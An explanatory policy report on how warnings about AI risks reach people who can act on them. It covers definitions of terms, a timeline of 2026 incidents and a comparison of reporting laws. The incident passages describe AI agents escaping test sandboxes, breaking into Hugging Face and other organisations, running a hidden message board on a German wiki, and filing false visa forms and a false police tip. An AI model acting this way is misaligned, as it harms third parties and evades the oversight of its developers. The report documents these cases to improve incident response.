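# Incident reporting and information sharing between those who spot AI risks and those who can act on them

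## How a warning about an AI system reaches someone who can act

AI incident reporting and information sharing are ways for people who notice that an AI system is dangerous to tell people who can reduce the danger. Older industries have had similar systems for decades. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, drew lessons from nine of those industries in the United States, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and pharmaceuticals. The AI versions are recent, and they exist because developers can only test a model before release for the failures they anticipate. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, write that such tests miss behaviour that emerges only in use, deliberate attacks, and uses that nobody planned for.

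The person who notices one of these failures is often not the one who has to deal with it. A risk identifier is anyone who notices a danger from an AI system, or an automated monitor that flags one. A risk responder is anyone with the power to reduce that danger, such as a developer, a regulator or a court. Each usually has only part of the information. For example, in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been, because the attack had used them. Until that exchange, OpenAI had not connected its own record of what its agents had been doing with the break-in that Hugging Face had recorded.

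Sometimes one organisation fills both roles. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in this way, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic could stop its own model without anyone's help. The department still needed to know, and Anthropic told the government itself. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. ("Super intelligence", or SI, has been the US administration's official name for all AI since September 2026 and implies no particular level of ability.)

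### Who notices, and who can act

Users see what a system produces and what it does to them, but they rarely know whether other people get the same result, or why. Employees see internal tests, logs and arguments about risk, though the person who reads a worrying result may have no say over the product. Outside researchers probe systems and can find a weakness before it hurts anyone. Third parties, such as a company whose network an agent has entered, see the damage but may not know that AI caused it. They may also have no account with the developer and no obvious address to write to. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises developers to set up channels for affected outsiders to contact them. This voluntary guidance from three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, covers incidents during the training and testing of AI agents.

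Automated monitors cover far more activity than people can. Developers filter inputs and outputs in real time and run slower checks on stored logs later. But Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 percent of incidents. These were production services, which their operators watch closely. Harm scattered across many users' lives is probably harder for monitors to catch.

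Aviation offers an example of how much extra groups of observers can add. Wei and Heim describe a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which most reports came through one central system. Staff of the US air traffic organisation supplied 7 percent of all reports in the database and added detail to another 7 percent that someone else had already filed. These shares are modest, but pilots and airlines had not supplied this information. Reports of AI incidents seem to come from an even wider mix of sources. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from a research organisation, traces public knowledge of that year's incidents to independent researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

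Responders have different powers. A developer can retrain a model, tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. A deployer, meaning a company that builds the model into its own product, can switch the product off and contact its customers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, gives examples of disruptive action during an incident, such as cutting affected machines off from the network, pausing further training and disabling applications. It also asks for agreed handoffs between developers, platforms and deployers, and for clear authority to take such steps, since an engineer who is technically able to take them may not have permission. Regulators can investigate, order a fix, impose a fine or warn the public, and prosecutors and courts can punish, but none of these authorities can repair a model themselves.

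It is sometimes hard to say who should respond to a warning. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A developer cannot recall downloaded copies of a model, so security agencies and the owners of infected machines would have to do much of the work.

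People also tend to complain to the company they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81 percent of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26 percent the manufacturer and 10 percent a government agency. For an AI user, the equivalent of the retailer is the company that provides the app. Today that company is often also the model's developer, but when it isn't, it has to pass the complaint on to reach the people who can change the model.

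### Flaw, hazard, near miss, incident

An invented example shows how the four terms differ. A pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicine doses. When a parent gives a child's weight in pounds, the chatbot mistakenly treats the number as kilograms. For a child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms), it recommends more than double the right dose.

The unit error is a flaw, a weakness in an AI system that could lead to harm, whether or not it has done so. It was already a flaw when the chatbot was on a developer's test machine. Once the pharmacy opens the chatbot to parents, there is also a hazard. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) records that safety engineers use this word for a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Security specialists use "vulnerability" for much the same thing when they are discussing software attacks. When a father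 reads the chatbot's answer aloud at the counter and the pharmacist corrects it, that is a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not. The next week, a mother follows the answer at home and her child falls ill. This is an incident, because the use or malfunction of an AI system has led to harm.

Others define these terms differently. Wei and Heim count near misses as a kind of incident, use "hazard" for the weakness itself, and call the weakness a "situation" once it comes into contact with the outside world. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many others have borrowed, reserves "incident" for actual harm. *Name it to tame it*, which explains the OECD's terms, uses "hazard" for events as well as circumstances, so the corrected dose at the counter would be a hazard too.

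NIST, NSA and CISA, by contrast, say an "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set, even if no outsider is harmed. Anthropic's stray visa applications seem to fit that definition, although it is hard to name anyone they hurt. The case of the sick child probably does not, because the chatbot was doing the job its owner gave it, but did it wrongly. A count of "AI incidents" therefore means little without the definition used, and the definitions that trigger legal duties are narrower still.

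Who can notice a problem also depends on what kind of problem it is. People notice an incident because of the harm it causes. A flaw that has not yet hurt anyone goes unnoticed until somebody looks for it, by deliberately attacking the system or running structured tests. Parents would notice the sick child, but a tester who thought to try pounds could find the unit error before anyone was hurt. A reporting channel built for parents may suit testers badly, and vice versa.

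### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes the three activities in its title. Writers on AI policy often use "sharing" and "reporting" interchangeably. The last row of the table applies the brief's distinctions to the pharmacy.

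| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an event, within a set period | At once, while the event unfolds |
| Direction | Many ways, among companies, researchers and governments | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the event |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
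| Pharmacy case | The developer tells other developers about the unit error | The pharmacy notifies the health regulator of the child's illness | The pharmacy switches the chatbot off and phones parents who asked about doses |

Wei and Heim also distinguish disclosure, in which one party releases information to the public or to the people affected. They use "reporting" more broadly than the Forum does, so a parent's complaint to the pharmacy counts as reporting.

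Confusing these activities causes practical problems. If telling peers about a near miss triggers a legal duty to report it, companies have a reason to stop telling them. The Frontier Model Forum also says bluntly that a duty to report does not create anyone able to respond. Its members include companies bound by reporting laws, so its preference for narrow duties deserves some caution. But The Future Society, a nonprofit without that interest, reaches a similar view about response capacity, which it says "exists on paper only" in its *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

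### The steps in between

Between the first sign of danger and a safer system lie seven steps, and a warning can die at any of them.

1. Detect: a person or a monitor picks up a sign that something is wrong. This fails when the signs lie scattered across developers, cloud providers and app makers, none of whom sees enough of them.
2. Recognise as important: somebody grasps that the sign matters. OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings weeks before its agents reached Hugging Face, according to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.
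3. Report: the identifier tells someone in a position to help. Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report, and that only 3 of the 12 reporting systems they surveyed accept anonymous ones.
4. Triage: the recipient decides which reports to handle first. That goes wrong when a form asks only for a model's name, while the developer also needs the version, the location and the route by which the user reached the model.
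5. Investigate: somebody establishes what happened and why. Outsiders often cannot, because, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, observe, public incident databases lack the activity logs and system details that developers hold.
6. Fix: a responder removes the cause or limits the damage. Only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any observable response, according to evidence that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites, though a company may also repair things without saying so.
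7. Spread the lesson: others with the same weakness hear of it. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a researcher who finds a flaw common to many models has to notify each developer separately.

If each of the seven steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, fewer than half of all warnings would get through (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The true rates are unknown, and the steps do not always come in this order. NIST, NSA and CISA list reporting last, after recovery. Wei and Heim suggest that for severe incidents it may work better to send a short notice soon after discovery and the findings later, because an authority that is told only after the repair cannot help with it.

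The seventh step is easy to neglect because the first system is safe by then, but other systems may have the same problem. Matias and Zhang report that after the OpenAI episode became public, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Any firm that had not known about its incident could learn from the news where to look. If a firm had known and kept quiet, the process had already failed at step three.

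### Three approaches

Proposals for improving the chain differ mainly in whom they rely on. In 2024, Dixon and Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued for a hybrid of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and the current debate is split between similar approaches.

One approach is mandatory reporting to a public authority. It mainly helps with the third step, because it obliges a company that knows of an incident to tell someone outside. A second approach is voluntary, confidential sharing, mostly among developers. (The voluntary tier in the CSET proposal is different, and is meant to catch incidents that fall outside the mandate.) Confidential sharing is aimed at the last step, and it can include flaws and near misses that no law covers, provided the participants trust that what they disclose won't be used against them. The third approach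 is open reporting by users, researchers and civil society. It involves more people in the first step and can leave a public record that a company cannot quietly set aside, but it depends on people who seldom have the logs and cannot fix the system themselves.

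## The incidents of 2026: who found out, who was told, and how late

Most of the AI incidents that came to light in 2026 happened while developers were training or testing models. The affected organisations had no reason to expect an AI agent, and the developers often did not know that one had left the test environment. The July intrusion into Hugging Face is the most fully documented, because both companies involved have published accounts of it.

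### OpenAI and Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an internal team noticed around 26 May that an agent was reaching the internet without permission and using a message board that agents had set up among themselves. The intrusion into Hugging Face began 46 days later.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability and advised that the test could go on. A second alert came on 5 July, after an internal service failed. Responders found evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service and shut it down the same day. The tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, although the team in May and the on-call staff in June had both come across it. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, later wrote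 to OpenAI that it had let evaluations continue after both alerts. That is right for June, but in July the tests seem to have stopped for about two days.

OpenAI did quickly report the flaw that the agents had exploited, telling JFrog, the maker of the software behind the failed service, on 6 July. Security teams have a familiar routine for reporting software flaws to suppliers. OpenAI seems to have had no routine as settled for agents that exceed their limits, since in August it was still working out which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test.

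The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it without outside help, removed the intruder and announced the attack on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model powered them or whose they were.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with commercial models, which Tom's Hardware identifies as Anthropic's, but they refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. By 16 July it could describe the attack in detail, but it had no way of sending that description to the company that could stop the agents, so it told law enforcement and the public instead.

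OpenAI read the announcement and got in touch on 17 July, as a customer worried about whether the attack had affected its own data. (Willison, working from a conference talk by OpenAI, dates this contact to 16 July.) Neither company yet had reason to think that the other had the information it was missing. If they had compared records that day, they might have found the link three days sooner.

Another alert went off inside OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, but had not yet connected the activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account, and their request to revoke the credentials revealed the connection. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and, in its own investigation, had found an OpenAI hostname and the same outside account. OpenAI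 told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Reuters reported, as summarised by Paganini (2026), that OpenAI did not notice until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI said this reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them. Its technical report, a month later, supports Reuters' order of events. The alert of 19 July was genuine, but it was set off by later activity on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out.

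It is harder to establish when the authorities were told. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July but could not name a culprit, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would now withdraw its complaint. On 23 July The National (2026) could not establish whether the White House or federal cybersecurity agencies had been notified, and the FBI declined to comment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that statement carries no date. Casar complained in September that OpenAI's written reply to Congress named no agency. California had no report either. A state official said that the event "did not meet the threshold"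 for one, Mission Local reported.

Other organisations also had to wait. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. It was notifying the owners of these services directly. The agents had been using one of the accounts since 9 July.

### What the other developers found

After the Hugging Face news, developers searched their own records. *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic announced this on 30 July and said it had contacted all three organisations. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the earliest intrusion dated from April and that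 neither Anthropic nor the organisations had been aware of any of them. The intrusions occurred in about one run in 47,000, so spot checks would probably have missed them.

On this account, both sides failed to detect the problem, but the account may be incomplete. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), the Office of Rep. Greg Casar complains that Anthropic did not fully answer most of the congressman's questions. One question was whether anyone at Anthropic, or at the testing firm Irregular, had seen odd network traffic before 23 July. If someone had, that person either did not understand what they saw or did not pass it on.

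Irregular also ran the tests in which models from Meta and Google broke into other companies. Meta disclosed its case on 5 August, and an Irregular spokesperson linked it to the problem Anthropic had announced a week earlier. Google's three intrusions happened in May, but Google confirmed them only on 18 September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. That was seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Ortutay's timeline does not give the date Google found out, so the delay could have been in detecting the intrusions or in deciding to disclose them.

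### Police, visas and government websites

The false tip to the Philadelphia police has the clearest dates. At 11:27 pm on 18 July, an Anthropic model used a form on the department's website for unsolved murders to claim it had seen someone near the scene. The department's system treated the message as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The spam filter prevented harm, but it also meant that no detective saw the tip and questioned its source. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October; it also informed the White House. The police made the matter public on 9 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported, and Anthropic published its own report that day.

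The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Most of the delay was in detection, because Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police. Even if it had called them the day after finding the tip, it would have been 73 days late. Hoefer similarly sees at least three separate time intervals in the case.

Anthropic's 20 stray visa applications probably went unnoticed for a long time too. They reached the State Department's live site in two batches, one in May and one in August. Anthropic seems to have missed the first batch, since catching it would have left time to prevent the second. The department received the forms, but they were incomplete and may have looked like the work of careless applicants. Anthropic made the episode public in October.

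The missing dates matter more in the Australian case. An OpenAI agent entered the public Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said that the agent had not accessed any personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach 98 days later, on 24 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said that the company had taken too long to reveal it. The published dates do not show when OpenAI discovered the breach. If it did so in June, it took three months to tell the government, but if it did so in September, its monitoring had failed and its reporting may have been prompt.

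The next day Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI systems, said it had found an attempted hack on the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the agents behind it appeared to come from OpenAI. A failed attack leaves little damage for a website's owner to notice, so outside observers are more useful. Also on 25 September, OpenAI announced that its own review had found agents interacting in unexpected ways with other government sites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, but no sign of a compromise. A day later it paused training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it delayed the release of a new model because its own researchers had raised safety concerns.

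### A German wiki

Outsiders also discovered what OpenAI's agents had been doing on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site that anyone can edit. Fortune (2026) reports that agents used it as a private message board for roughly two months and made more than 15,000 edits. The site's moderators noticed and began deleting pages in June. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, so the moderators had a better clue to who was responsible than Hugging Face did. It is not known whether they wrote to OpenAI.

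SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026) reports that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, spotted the activity in August and gave its findings to Reuters, which published the story on 4 September. The researchers went to the press before OpenAI had a chance to read their findings, and the company said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not seen.

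But OpenAI may already have known. According to Common Dreams, the researchers' report suggests that OpenAI became aware of the activity by 21 June and apparently intervened, after which the agents stopped posting. Common Dreams also cites a Reuters claim that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look harder at this kind of behaviour but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its agents hacked the site. If the June date is right, the company had detected the problem, but there was no public report for the next 75 days.

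### The delays side by side

All dates in the table are from 2026. Where only a month is known, the delay is a range or a minimum.

| Case | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: before 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents: 20 July | Hugging Face found the attack itself and learned the source on 20 July | Attack: 16 July; OpenAI's role: 21 July | 9 days until OpenAI knew, 10 until the public did |
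| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | Late July | By 30 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months from the first intrusion |
| Google model at three companies | May | Unknown | Unknown | 18 September | 110 to 140 days in all |
| Meta model at one company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Unknown |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 days to detection, 9 to notice, 2 to publication; 83 in all |
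| Visa applications | May and August | Unknown | Unknown | October | At least 4 months from the first application |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Unknown | Unknown | 24 September | 98 days in all |
| US Education Department site | Unknown | Transluce: by 25 September | Unknown | 25 September | Unknown |
| German wiki | About two months, apparently until 22 June | Moderators: June; OpenAI: perhaps by 21 June; researchers: August | Moderators noticed it themselves | 4 September | 75 days from OpenAI's possible detection |

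The Hugging Face case has by far the shortest full delay, and in that case the victim had a capable security team and published its findings within days. Most of the unknown dates are those on which developers found out and told the people affected. Outsiders need those dates to judge whether a company was slow to notice an incident or to disclose it, and whether it met any legal deadline that runs from discovery. California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report the incidents its law covers, and Anthropic's nine days in the Philadelphia case would have met that deadline.

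### What the known cases leave out

These cases are a selected sample, so we can't estimate the rate of incidents or the average delay from them. We know about each one because a victim noticed, a developer searched its logs and published the result, or an outsider happened to look. The run of announcements between July and October partly reflects how hard people were searching after the Hugging Face incident, and most of the events themselves were older.

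KQED warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not mean they had nothing to disclose. Meta made a disclosure within weeks. In September, Google disclosed intrusions that had happened before KQED's warning.

Even the companies that have disclosed the most have not given a full count of incidents. Casar asked OpenAI and Anthropic how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted limits, and how many of those events they had disclosed to anyone. He says neither company answered these questions. In a footnote to its reply, OpenAI acknowledged earlier activity in May and June but did not count or describe it.

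The sample probably over-represents break-ins at organisations that keep good logs. It would rarely include harm to people who never learn that AI was involved. The sample also leaves out the slowest cases, because an incident enters the table only once somebody has found it. A break-in from May that is still undiscovered in December has already gone unnoticed for longer than any delay listed here.

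## The case for mandatory reports to a public authority

For most of the incidents of 2026, US developers decided for themselves whom to tell and when. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no general federal duty to disclose a model's dangerous behaviour before it has caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies do have to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public if no data was exposed and no investors were affected.

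Supporters of mandatory reporting don't want developers to decide whether to report AI risks. They argue that developers see most of the evidence, but that disclosing it hurts the developers and mostly helps others. They conclude that developers will disclose too little unless the law requires it, and that only a public authority can compel anyone to act on what is disclosed.

### The argument step by step

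Developers hold the logs of training runs and tests, and they employ people who can interpret them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, starts from the premise that frontier companies have much of the relevant technical expertise. (Contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic and to the state office that receives California's incident reports.) The 2026 cases mostly support this. Hugging Face could describe the attack on its systems in detail, but it had to talk to OpenAI to establish whose agents were responsible. On the German wiki, though, outsiders worked out a good deal from account names alone. Developers also may not have examined the evidence they hold. Anthropic's records contained three intrusions that the company found only when it searched them.

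The benefits of disclosure go largely to others, while the company that discloses gets bad publicity and questions from Congress. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) gives the example of a developer that updates its own safety levels after learning of a risk another company found. Wei and Heim add that incident data can help insurers estimate risks and help anyone assessing whether a safety measure works.

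Suppose that disclosing a failure would cost a developer $5 million in lost business and legal fees. Disclosure would also save the developer $1 million, because outsiders would help with the repair, and save ten other developers $1 million each, because they could fix the same fault. The companies would gain $6 million in total, but the developer that disclosed the failure would lose $4 million, so it would keep quiet if it considered only its own interest.

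A legal duty to report changes this calculation because a developer that stays silent risks a fine. The expected cost of silence depends on the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. With a fine of $1 million and a one-in-ten chance, silence costs the developer an expected $100,000, far too little to outweigh the $4 million. Many companies obey the law for other reasons, including their reputation and their lawyers' advice. Still, the economic argument is much stronger for a mandate with serious penalties or good detection than for one with neither.

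In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, the California Legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public. The record of 2026 is more mixed. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that nobody else had noticed, but only once the whole industry was under scrutiny, and Google waited until a newspaper asked. Nobody can count the incidents that companies have kept to themselves, so the extent of under-reporting is unknown.

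Other developers can pass on a warning and journalists can embarrass a company, but only a public authority can order it to stop. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes a legally mandated incident regime for frontier AI. It groups frontier AI with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life-science research as "security-critical" sectors, meaning those that pose extreme risks to national security. However, the regime would apply only after a model is deployed, so it would have missed most of the 2026 break-ins, which happened during training and testing.

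The case for reporting to a public authority depends on that authority having the power to act on what it learns. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI objects that California's SB 53 does not provide for an emergency response. Officials who learned from a report that a catastrophe was imminent would need legal authority to respond quickly.

### How the existing mandates work

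California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put extra duties on "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Illinois's SB 315 also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Singer and colleagues describe it as a similar framework inspired by California's law.

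Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
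| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office, DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
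| Who may read a report | Cal OES and the Attorney General, who may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies | DIGIT; the state's public-records law does not apply | The AI Office and national authorities, under a duty of confidentiality |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

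In both states, the 24-hour notice goes to the police or another suitable public safety agency.

California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline can also run from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A company in New York therefore gains nothing by delaying its formal conclusion. Anthropic took nine days to notify the Philadelphia police of the false tip, six days longer than New York's deadline allows, though it is doubtful that either law would require a report of such a tip.

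The European Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in. If the five-day limit applied and ran from 20 July, when OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, the first report was due by 25 July.

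In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, by up to 16 months. Providers of those systems have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The proposal did not change the reporting duty for general-purpose models.

The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company it can fine, which has revenue of just over $500 million. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, California's maximum is 0.01 percent of revenue, while the EU's is 3 percent, or $300 million. California also exempts smaller frontier developers from the fine but not from the duty to report, so a start-up with plenty of investment and little revenue could ignore the reporting rule without being fined.

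In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. New York also leaves enforcement to its Attorney General, and IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, notes that the RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue. Someone harmed by an incident that a company should have reported cannot sue the company under either provision.

### What goes into a report, and who sees it

California's form covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. In a follow-up to its proposal for hybrid reporting, CSET recommended that mandatory reports also include technical data, the severity of the harm, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. It also recommended that an independent agency investigate, because some facts may not be apparent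 when a company files its report. An official can learn from a four-item report that something happened, but the report will rarely contain enough for another developer to look for the same fault.

Another developer is unlikely to see the report anyway. California's law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response. Before Cal OES or the Attorney General passes a report to another part of government, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The law doesn't provide for sending reports to other developers. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* advertises wider access to incident reports than in California. But the public can't use New York's records law to obtain them, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *New York's AI Safety Law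 Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

This secrecy is a problem for the economic argument. The main reason for overriding a developer's own interest was that ten other developers would benefit. If the report stays in a government office, those ten benefit only if officials turn it into a warning. There are good reasons to keep an unpatched flaw secret, but they weaken once the developer has fixed it.

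Both states also collect some information before anything goes wrong. Large developers must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. In California, only officials with a specific need to know may see them. The summaries could alert officials to a danger inside a company before it becomes an incident, if the company has assessed it honestly.

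New York is still setting up the office that will receive these reports. Fees on developers will pay for it. Spangler (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in September, a little over three months before the law takes effect (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

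### Attempts to strengthen the law

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require every developer above the 10²⁶ threshold to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. An earlier draft allowed 15 days. Heavier duties, including independent audits, would depend on a company's revenue and its spending on AI.

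The bill also at least partly addresses ARI's objection. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company, after finding in writing that a catastrophe was imminent. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. But the bill does not let the department demand the documents behind an incident report, provides no money for the new office, and does not require the Secretary to act on what developers report. It would also replace parts of the state laws.

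In mid-September, Merken and Scarcella wrote that the United States still did not generally require developers to report dangerous AI behaviour when they discovered it. They also described a Senate proposal based on a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask companies for evidence that they were taking precautions. Such a rule covers what a company does before an incident, so it would complement a reporting duty.

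OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to make the law stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The request had obvious public-relations value a month after the Hugging Face disclosure, but it also addressed a real gap, because a reporting deadline that starts at discovery is of little use if developers aren't monitoring for incidents.

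On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including wider incident reporting, by 16 November (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The state published its proposals on 18 November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, make companies prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law. Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, which makes quick change difficult without a two-thirds vote or emergency powers.

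### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief contains the most comprehensive current proposals for improving these laws. Each recommendation corresponds to something that went wrong, or nearly went wrong, in the 2026 cases.

1. Require reports of near misses as well as incidents. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Most of the year's known break-ins began there.
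3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The fullest account of what happened inside OpenAI is the one that OpenAI wrote.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it several days before it knew whose they were.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve. Anthropic could find its three intrusions because it still had records of more than 141,000 test runs.
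6. Pilot safe harbours, which would shield companies from specified legal consequences if they report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, check that they have done it, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry. OpenAI had resumed its tests four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

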